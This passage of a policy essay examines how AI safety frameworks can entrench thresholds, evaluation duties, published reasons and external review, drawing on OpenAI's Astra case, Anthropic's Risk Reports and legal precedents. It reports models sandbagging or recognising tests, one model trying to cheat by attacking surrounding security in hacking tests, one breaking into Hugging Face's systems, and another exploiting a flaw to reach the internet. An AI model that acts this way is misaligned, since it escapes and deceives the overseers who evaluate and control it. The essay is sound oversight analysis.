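Tiers can fail because drafters are tempted to put everything they care about in the top one, which would make the constitution as rigid as one with a single tier. Opponents can also weaken a protected rule by changing an unprotected one that it depends on. For example, a safety framework might protect the duty to seek external review but leave the reviewers' budget to an ordinary decision.

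A constitution usually treats an amendment the same way whichever direction it goes. A safety framework has a reason to treat tightening and loosening a threshold differently, because a developer that tightens one needlessly loses some time and money but can reverse the change, while a developer that loosens one wrongly may not get the chance to reverse it. The Clean Air Act doesn't distinguish between the two, so its shortcut for revising the soot limit early can be used to tighten or loosen it.

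But if loosening a threshold is much harder than tightening it, a developer will hesitate to tighten. It might want to try a stricter threshold for a few months to see whether its tests can support it, but decide not to because it couldn't easily go back. A rule that let trial thresholds expire automatically would remove most of this problem.

A procedure also needs a rule for what happens when a step isn't finished. OpenAI's federal proposal includes a compulsory government evaluation before release, but Khan notes that the evaluators couldn't block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. She concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up. If the agency could complete twelve evaluations a year and developers submitted twenty models a year, eight models a year would be released without one. If developers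 had to wait for the evaluation instead, eight models would be waiting at the end of the first year and sixteen at the end of the second, and a government that disliked a company could delay its products by not evaluating them.

Both defaults reward delay. If silence counts as approval, a developer gains by handing over the model late, and if it counts as refusal, an official can refuse without giving a reason. Refusal is the safer default for a threshold change, since the developer can usually keep working under the old threshold while it waits. It still needs a fallback, such as a replacement reviewer, so that one person's delay doesn't become a permanent veto.

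### A clause and a test run

The following clause combines these choices. It assumes a law enforced by a regulator, and trustees who are independent of the developer's management.

> 1. The developer tests every new model, publishes the reasons for its decisions and gives external reviewers access. Only the regulator may change these duties or this clause, after 90 days' public notice.
> 2. The developer may tighten a threshold at once. It may do so as a trial of up to six months, after which the old threshold returns.
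> 3. To loosen a threshold, the developer publishes the new wording and its evidence. A reviewer approved by the regulator then has 45 days to publish an opinion. The board and the trustees must both agree, and the change takes effect 30 days after they do.
> 4. A change loosens a threshold if it would free any existing or planned model from a safeguard. A new method of measurement counts as a change. If it is unclear whether a change loosens a threshold, the developer must treat it as a loosening unless the reviewer certifies within ten days that it is not one.
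> 5. The old threshold applies until every step is complete. If the reviewer is late, the regulator appoints another. A failure to respond does not count as consent.
> 6. No change may reduce safeguards below the minimum in the schedule. Only the regulator may revise the schedule, and it must review it every year.

A hypothetical developer's framework requires extra security for any model that doubles the pace of AI research. The developer measures the pace with a new model at 2.1 times normal. The security work would delay the release by three months, so on 1 March the developer proposes to replace "doubles" with "triples". As evidence, it shows that its measurements can be off by 0.4 in either direction, so the true figure might be only 1.7.

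The reviewer publishes an opinion on 15 April. She accepts the size of the error but points out that the true figure might equally be 2.5, and that an unreliable measurement is a reason to measure better rather than to change the threshold. The board approves the change a week later, but the trustees read her opinion and reject the change, so the threshold stays the same.

On 1 May the developer proposes a different change. It would keep "doubles" but measure the pace over six months instead of three, which roughly halves the error. The new method puts the model at 1.8. Because the model would no longer need the extra security, the change counts as a loosening even though the wording of the threshold stays the same. The reviewer checks the method against older models, finds that it would have classified them correctly, and supports it on 1 June. The board and the trustees agree on 10 June,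 and the change takes effect on 10 July.

The developer has spent more than four months on this, longer than the security work would have taken. The clause is partly meant to cause this delay, so that changing a threshold is not the quickest way to release a particular model. The developer could have released the model at any time with the extra security in place. Even after 10 July, it can't remove its filters against weapons misuse, because those are in the schedule.

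The full route can also delay an honest correction. If the board and trustees took a week to agree, it would last 82 days. Anthropic rewrote its definition of dramatic acceleration on 2 April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the full route, the April change would have taken effect on 23 June, and the company would have worked for most of the spring with a definition it already knew was ambiguous. The ten-day certificate exists for such cases, but a reviewer might not have granted it, because Anthropic described the April revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged that the change to this threshold had some substance.

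A company can adopt most of this without legislation. Anthropic could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote on any amendment that affects the trust's own powers, external review or the lowest permitted level of protection, and leave everything else to the board. Anthropic could then no longer change those three things quickly, and the arrangement would work only if the trust were willing to vote against amendments.

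The regulator's own power is harder to limit. Under the sixth clause, a new government could appoint a regulator who lowered the minimum for every developer at once, and no trustee could stop it. Legislators could give parliament three months to object, as in the European arrangement, or write the minimum into the law itself, as the Clean Air Act does with its health goal. A minimum set in law would be harder to lower, but this works only for one that is unlikely to go out of date. A requirement for "filters at least as effective as those of 2026" might be obsolete within two years, while a duty to keep a model from significantly helping an amateur make a biological weapon could probably stay in force for decades.

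## The duty to evaluate

If a rule requires only that developers test every new model, a developer could comply by running a brief test the day before release and filing the score. Whether the duty constrains developers in practice depends on what triggers an evaluation, who designs it, how hard the testers try, what they record, and which decision must wait for the results.

### What sets off an evaluation

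A planned release usually triggers the duty to evaluate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. An existing model needs a new evaluation if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of its use, for example by publishing its weights, or if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

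If release triggers the duty to evaluate, the duty can begin very late. In November 2026 METR described three unreleased models that were speeding up research inside Anthropic and had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls, staff who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but a company can evidently rely on a model for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

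A trigger based on a jump in capability has a different problem: somebody has to measure the model to detect the jump. The rule therefore needs a simple measurement that developers already take. This could be computing power or perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for models. But perplexity depends on the chosen text and on how a model splits it into pieces, so a regulator would have to standardise both before comparing companies.

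A fixed schedule is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it applies regardless of what the developer is doing, and Anthropic's three-month interval led to rushed work. The best rule is probably to evaluate at whichever trigger comes first.

OpenAI has recently moved towards earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier check, in which developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally the document would be a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

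### How hard the testers must try

If a model writes a working cyberattack in 5 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, of getting at least one working attack, if the attempts are independent, and can easily tell which one worked. The tester could therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't write a working attack, only because they made too few attempts.

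OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. These instructions are general enough to last, whereas a fixed number of attempts would become outdated because attempts get cheaper every year.

Developers usually design the tests themselves, often with outside specialists. The developer's staff know the model best, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring result, which is one reason to involve outside evaluators.

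At OpenAI, testers put their results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. Each automated test has a preset score, and a model that reaches it may be near a threshold. But the group also weighs other evidence, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

The record should include the number of attempts as well as the score. If a model behaves well in 100 out of 100 tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 3 per cent. After only 10 clean tests, it could be about 26 per cent.

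Release has to wait at OpenAI's High level, and both release and further development have to wait at its Critical level. Delaying development matters most for models that could do harm inside the company, because withholding their release doesn't prevent that harm.

### Why the duty outlives the test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. A perfect score doesn't show how much further a model's abilities go, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that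 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

A developer with a legal duty to run ExploitBench could have stopped at the first score. If the duty were instead to find out whether the model can break into well-protected systems, the developer would have had to keep testing.

However, the duty may outlast anyone's ability to carry it out. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes about half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It has said its 2026 task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer required to assess whether a model can work alone for a month would still have to answer, but would rely largely on judgement until someone built longer tasks.

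### When nobody can tell

An evaluation without a pass mark doesn't have to change what a developer does. The developer can report that a new model is much better at biology than the last one, add that the evidence is hard to interpret, and release the model as planned. A pass mark helps only if the results fall clearly on one side of it, which they often don't for severe risks.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic applied its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model added little risk of weapons misuse. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects models to stay in this zone for a long time.

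It is also unclear whether AI research at Anthropic has sped up enough to cross the company's threshold, which is a doubling. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, although Anthropic measures the doubling against a somewhat different baseline. If we loosely treat the interval as a probability distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. Whether a developer with this data has to act depends on the burden of proof. It can carry on if it must act only on proof of a doubling, but it has to act now if it must do so unless it can rule one out.

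How much doubt should be enough to justify stopping depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly carrying on is *k* times as bad as wrongly stopping, the developer should stop when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). A 40 per cent probability is enough if *k* is above 1.5, and if *k* is 19, anything above 5 per cent is enough. Nobody knows *k* for a catastrophe, but a rule with the condition "unless the developer can rule it out" implies some value of *k*, and it is better to state that value than to leave it to whoever interprets the rule.

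Anthropic's subjective judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 was "no", but the company still reported on the model's risks because it had promised in advance to do so whichever way the judgement went. A report is a small burden compared with a halt, though, and Anthropic might not have made the same promise if keeping it had meant stopping work.

Testing one model at a time can miss a danger that comes from the trend across models. Zinner points out that the day before Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, it stated in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the declaration was not about any single current model. Faster progress shows up in a finished model's scores only after the research behind that model is over. An evaluation duty for this risk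 therefore has to cover forecasts, although outsiders find them harder to check than scores.

A model that recognises a test may also distort the result by behaving better than usual or by hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This affects some of the most reassuring evidence about Astra. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, but the result would have been the same if it had spotted the trap.

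If a model hides its abilities, OpenAI's framework lets testers either find a method that defeats the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. The upper bound is a default rule for when measurement fails, and it can work even if nobody finds a way to defeat sandbagging.

### Astra and the Critical level

The case of Astra is the best argument for fixing a threshold as well as a duty to evaluate. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

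In July 2026, before OpenAI had finished evaluating Astra, another of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra had no part in the breach. After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after specialists had used Astra to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level.

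OpenAI slowed down in several ways that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and the company's posts before and after it show roughly which of these slowdowns resulted from the threshold.

| What OpenAI did | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Straight after the breach | The breach |
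| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks | Both events in the August account; the September account places it after the breach |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | From 7 August | The finding on Astra |
| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools, not only training and tests | From 7 August | The finding on Astra |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both events, and a need for more evidence about the models' behaviour |
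| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | At release | The Critical designation |

The breach caused the broadest pauses and started much of the security work that the later restrictions on Astra relied on. Another incident had a similar effect in September, when a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This pause did not require a model to cross a threshold. On this record, incidents stopped more work than thresholds did, but a company that waits for an incident learns about the danger after damage has occurred.

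Because OpenAI had a duty to evaluate Astra, it made the finding before anyone outside the company could use the model. The testers knew from the written threshold which ability mattered, and that it mattered during development. Without the threshold, the tests would still have shown that Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's managers could have argued for weeks about whether "much better" called for a pause. Instead, they had to decide whether Astra met a threshold that the company had published before it knew which model might meet it.

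This counts against leaving thresholds entirely open. Locking in only the procedure would have required the tests but let OpenAI reword the Critical level as soon as the first results came in. OpenAI didn't do so, but another developer might have. A threshold stated in words that is harder to loosen than to tighten would have kept the question the same while still allowing new tests.

However, the threshold did not work quite as written. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued other training and tests. It had a fair defence, because the framework requires a halt only for models that have reached the level, and only extra safeguards during development for those forecast to reach it. By the time OpenAI firmly concluded that the level had been reached, it also believed its safeguards were good enough for release, but it had decided for itself what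 "good enough" meant. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised this in 2025, saying that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Nobody can say how OpenAI would have treated Astra without the breach a few weeks earlier. Its engineers were already rebuilding the research systems, the public was watching, and a finding of "probably fine" would have been unusually hard to defend. A company with no recent breach and a rival about to launch could have interpreted the same results more leniently.

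### Making the duty bite

To bind a developer, an entrenched duty to evaluate first needs a trigger that the developer can't postpone. An evaluation could fall due when staff start using a model, when training passes a set multiple of the computing power used to train the last evaluated model, or six months after the last evaluation, whichever comes first. The developer's own logs would show the date. If the developer missed it, it would have to stop using the model until it had finished the evaluation, which would make evaluating late worse for the developer than evaluating on time.

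The duty must also require a finding, since a developer can publish test scores without saying what they mean. For each threat, the developer should have to choose between "below the threshold", "at or above it" and "cannot rule it out", and say what result would have changed its answer. "Cannot rule it out" needs a definition, for example that the testers put the probability of a crossing above 5 per cent. That figure would be a judgement rather than a measurement, and it should stay open to revision like any other number. If the testers think the model recognised the tests and may have held back, the developer should not be allowed to choose "below the threshold".

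When evaluators cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the default rule determines what happens next. The safest default is to require the same safeguards as for a model that has crossed it, until better evidence arrives. OpenAI has done something similar voluntarily. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that the company plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks.

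This default puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is best placed to run more tests. But if models stay in the grey zone for years, defaulting to a complete halt would create the pressure against honest findings that Karnofsky described. The default will be easier to sustain if it normally requires safeguards that a developer can build, and requires a halt only when no adequate safeguard exists.

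Such a rule would have changed little at OpenAI on 7 August 2026, because the company was already doing most of what the rule required. It would have had more effect three weeks later, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run on its own judgement that the new requirements were sufficient. The rule would have required OpenAI to record a finding for the models in that run before restarting it. If the finding was still "cannot rule it out", OpenAI would have had to keep the Critical safeguards in place throughout the run.

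## The duty to publish reasons

After evaluating a model, a developer must still decide whether to use it, release it or continue training it. A duty to publish reasons requires developers to explain that decision but leaves the choice to them.

A duty to publish reasons can change what a developer does. Someone who has to write out an argument may notice that part of it is missing. A manager who wants to relax a safeguard may drop the idea if she would have to defend it in public. Once the reasons are published, employees, journalists and regulators have specific claims to dispute. Outsiders can see these disputes, but they need insiders to tell them whether the duty changed anything before publication.

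### A report that staff had to keep up to date

When Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and thought the exercise helped. Staff had to collect information from across the company, and afterwards they better understood where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

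The report also affected later decisions. When colleagues discussed exempting a customer from the weapons filters, or changing how the filters worked, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk without forbidding them. If a filter kept blocking vaccine researchers, for example, the company could loosen it for them and say why.

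This is the recollection of one insider, who led the move from strict commitments to published reports. He doesn't say how many changes staff abandoned because they would have had to explain them.

People also have to notice a change before they can hesitate over it. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), explains that a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem. This seems to have been an accident, so nobody had to defend it. Writing about the safeguards in the February 2026 Risk Report didn't expose it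 either. Anthropic published the report while the filters were still off, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has regularly required such explanations. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the threats it considers, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. For each threat, it analyses the risk that remains after the safeguards and discusses whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether and why the benefits justify it.

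Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a report, it must either follow that description or track and report any noteworthy departure. This rule generalizes what Karnofsky saw with the filters.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss safeguards that changed or lapsed, even temporarily, and goals that it altered or missed. If it started using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. GovAI notes that no other leading AI company explains its decisions in such a structured way. But Anthropic judges its own past decisions, and GovAI also points out that the company sets its own goals and decides what to redact.

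More requirements apply when a decision depends on what rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argues that its new model adds little risk because competitors already offer something similar. It must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also set out any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if the argument about rivals plays a "major role" in the decision.

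Management could therefore avoid the trust by describing its rivals' conduct as one consideration among several. An easy fix would be to let the trust decide whether the argument played a major role.

GovAI doubts that an admission of high risk would have much effect. It expects that admitting in a report that the risk is unacceptable, while still justifying release, would cause less of a reaction than pausing, or than breaking a promise to pause.

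Weighing benefits is the easiest part to do badly. In the February report, Anthropic spent about four pages on the benefits of being a frontier AI company, and a single page on both the overall risk-benefit determination and the review of past decisions. There was little to review in a first report, but the choice of benefits is a bigger problem. If it is good for the world that Anthropic stays at the frontier, that is a reason to build almost any model that keeps it there. It would be more useful to ask what the world would lose if the company delayed a particular model by three months.

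### What a reader could check in August 2026

Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. An outsider could test some of the report's reasoning without access to the company.

| What Anthropic reported | What a reader can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the reworded threshold for novel weapons | Whether they might have met the old wording | The evidence about how much they help |
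| A search of the contractors' conversations found no clear misuse | How many conversations staff read closely | Whether the search missed anything |
| Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Whether this follows from the kinds of evidence listed | Whether the models behaved naturally when tested |

The row on weapons is the most revealing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's change log makes the rewording look like a clarification. But the company also reported that its models may give significant uplift to such attackers, which suggests that they might have crossed the old threshold. If so, the May revision loosened it. The change may still have been right,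 but a reader can now ask Anthropic whether it changed the threshold because its models had crossed it, which she couldn't have done from the log alone.

For the contractors' conversations, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the whole affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and staff read 62 closely, or about one in 20. Most of the reassurance therefore depends on how well the model searched.

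The argument about misalignment is a series of numbered claims, which makes it easier to test. In the August report, Anthropic claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can put their own numbers on these words. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the probability that the misalignment exists and the precautions would fail against it is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, the probability rises to 2 per cent. The model would still have to attempt something catastrophic, but the conclusion clearly depends a great deal on what "very unlikely" means.

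Publishing reasons lets a reader examine the evidence for them. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training it actually used, and its alignment tests. These could fail together. If models can tell when they are being tested, both the tests and the good record of earlier models become less reassuring.

Some of the report was uncomfortable for Anthropic to publish. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and conceded that the discovery about the filters made other unknown problems more likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted to being less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tests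 no longer registered improvements. A duty to publish only test scores would not have produced that admission.

### When a bad reason can undo a decision

Readers who find a flaw in a Risk Report can write about it, but if the flaw is in an American agency's reasons, they can often take the agency to court.

In 1977 the American government decided to require airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Four years later, under a new president, the road safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. It argued that manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court set the cancellation aside. All nine justices faulted the agency for never explaining why it didn't require airbags alone, since the problem with detachable belts didn't apply to airbags.

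The Court left the agency free to cancel the rule again with a better explanation. Instead, in 1984, the agency issued a new rule that phased in airbags or automatic belts unless enough states required people to wear seat belts.

In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled on how well an agency must justify a change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single swear word on television as indecent, after years of letting isolated ones pass, and the broadcaster Fox objected. By five votes to four, the Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

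This would be a sensible test to apply when a developer loosens a threshold. It would have required Anthropic to acknowledge that its new wording for novel weapons excluded models that the old wording might have covered. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it gives outside readers no comparable way to challenge a poor justification.

The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in 1990 that court review had pushed this same road safety agency away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars, because recalls were easier to defend before a judge. An AI developer that could lose in court over every imperfect explanation might likewise stop revising thresholds that needed revision.

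American environmental law imposes a much weaker duty. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to publish a detailed study of the environmental effects before they take a major action. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a planned ski resort in Washington State argued that the Forest Service also needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, writing that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It said the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if this meant losing the entire local mule deer herd, provided it had studied the loss first.

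The Court gave agencies still more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court ruled that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to agencies on how far such a study has to go. Opponents could never challenge the outcome under this law, and the ruling makes it harder for them to challenge the depth of the analysis.

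The car and deer cases differ because of the laws behind them. The road safety agency had a legal duty to promote safety, so a judge could ask whether its reasons served that purpose. The environmental law requires a study but no particular result, so any honest conclusion complies with it.

Risk Reports are closer to the environmental studies, because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how large a benefit must be to justify a given level of risk. A legislator who wanted the explanation to constrain the developer would have to add a standard that the developer's reasons could fail to meet. That standard could be modest, such as requiring the decision to be consistent with the developer's own published thresholds.

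### The governor's letters

Since 1997, Britain has combined a revisable inflation target with a lasting duty to explain misses. The government sets the target for the Bank of England. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why the Bank missed the target, what it is doing in response and when it expects inflation to return to target. If inflation is still outside that range after three months, the governor writes again.

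The first letter came in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 per cent against a target of 2 per cent. The target had been 2.5 per cent, on a different measure of prices, until December 2003, when the government changed it but kept the requirement to write letters. The government wasn't legally bound to keep the requirement, because both it and the target are in the instructions the government gives the Bank, and a finance minister could drop one as easily as change the other. The requirement has lasted through habit, and probably because abolishing it would look bad.

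The Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank of England, publishes the inflation figure, so the Bank can't avoid writing a letter by deciding that it hasn't missed its target. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, so its duty to explain can depend on whether it is willing to admit that it has.

It is much harder to show that the letters improve policy. They didn't keep inflation from reaching 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and the Bank had other reasons to want inflation lower. A governor who misses the target faces no penalty beyond embarrassment and can blame energy prices, often correctly. But each letter includes the date by which inflation is expected to return to target, which readers can compare with what happens.

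### What experiments found

Psychologists have tested whether people think better when they know they must justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that having to justify oneself often makes no difference or makes thinking worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and two colleagues, people who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved their own opinions towards those views, while people who didn't know them thought in a more balanced and self-critical way. Those who had committed to an opinion before they had to justify it mostly looked for arguments in its favour.

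Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons. It should also care more about how they reached the judgement than about how things turned out. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students chose a product to promote, learned that it had done badly and then divided up more money. Those who expected others to judge how they decided put less into the failing product than those who expected to answer for the results.

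A larger and longer study complicates this apparent support for procedures. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to four groups. One was accountable for its reasoning, one for its accuracy, one for both and one for neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the fourth, but the accuracy group did better than the reasoning group, and its lead grew over time. The reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge, since people who read its explanations made better forecasts themselves. The group accountable for both forecast better than the reasoning group and wrote more useful explanations than the accuracy group.

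The tournament probably favoured accuracy because forecasters kept finding out whether they had been right. Lerner and Tetlock's review drew mostly on short experiments without such feedback. AI safety includes questions with and without it. No developer can learn from repeated catastrophes, so others can judge only its reasoning about them. But it could make and score many smaller forecasts, such as whether anyone will get past its filters in the next six months.

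A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that was 90 per cent sure its filters would hold would score 0.01 if they held and 0.81 if they failed. At 60 per cent it would score 0.16 or 0.36. Lower scores are better, so a company does worse if it is falsely confident or if it constantly hedges when it knows the answer. Anthropic has to outline its plans in each Risk Report but doesn't have to make forecasts that anyone could score. A few such forecasts would give it some of the accountability that worked best in the tournament.

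### Stock phrases, black bars and hindsight

A developer can publish reasons that would fit any decision. "The benefits of this model include advancing safety research" would be just as true of the next model. The developer also has a motive to write this way, because vague reasons are harder to criticise. For its February report, Anthropic gave a specific reason for thinking that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this reason relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Because the reason was specific, METR could examine the survey, and it concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim about risk.

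A disclosure rule should penalize vague reasons more heavily than mistaken ones. It could require the developer to name the strongest objection its own staff raised, say what evidence would have changed the decision, and include a few forecasts that readers can score later. A regulator could reject a report that lacked these without having to decide whether the developer was right.

Redaction can remove the one fact an argument depends on. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the August report was. The model rated the report mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had cut the most informative incident entirely. Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it. A company's own model can't adequately replace an independent critic, but readers at least learned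 that something important was missing.

There are often good grounds for redaction. For example, METR's November 2026 study of the pace of research at Anthropic appeared with much of the detail removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

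Someone who has read both the full and redacted versions can tell the public how much the redactions matter. For a trial report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In its later review of the August report, METR had the right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on information Anthropic had redacted. A rule could also make redactions expire. Many commercial secrets in AI are stale after a year or two, so the rule could require developers to restore each passage after a fixed period unless they showed that publishing it would still be dangerous.

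The hardest failure to detect is a reason that someone wrote after making the decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the American government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary claimed that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. That would have been a respectable reason, but internal records showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had gone looking for a department to request it.

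Risk Reports are vulnerable to this because they appear on a schedule, often after the decisions they explain. Their information can also be up to 30 days old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now "quite a while". Amodei's proposed law would help with the order of events by requiring risk assessments before training or internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

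A developer could also deposit its reasons with its trustees or a regulator before making a decision and publish them afterwards, with any later changes marked. It could then keep a launch secret and take its time over the public version, but it couldn't change its stated reasons unnoticed. This wouldn't stop an executive who had already privately made up her mind. But if the release went badly, investigators could compare the dated reasons with the company's internal messages. A similar comparison led the Supreme Court to reject the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

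## External review

In a Risk Report, Anthropic explains its own decisions. An outside reviewer can check the evidence and tell the public whether it supports Anthropic's conclusions. How useful the review is depends on when it is due, who picks and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see and publish, whether the review is finished before the decision, and what happens if the reviewer disagrees.

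### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version can't judge whether the conclusions hold. It also requires review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to work towards regular review, which it calls an experiment.

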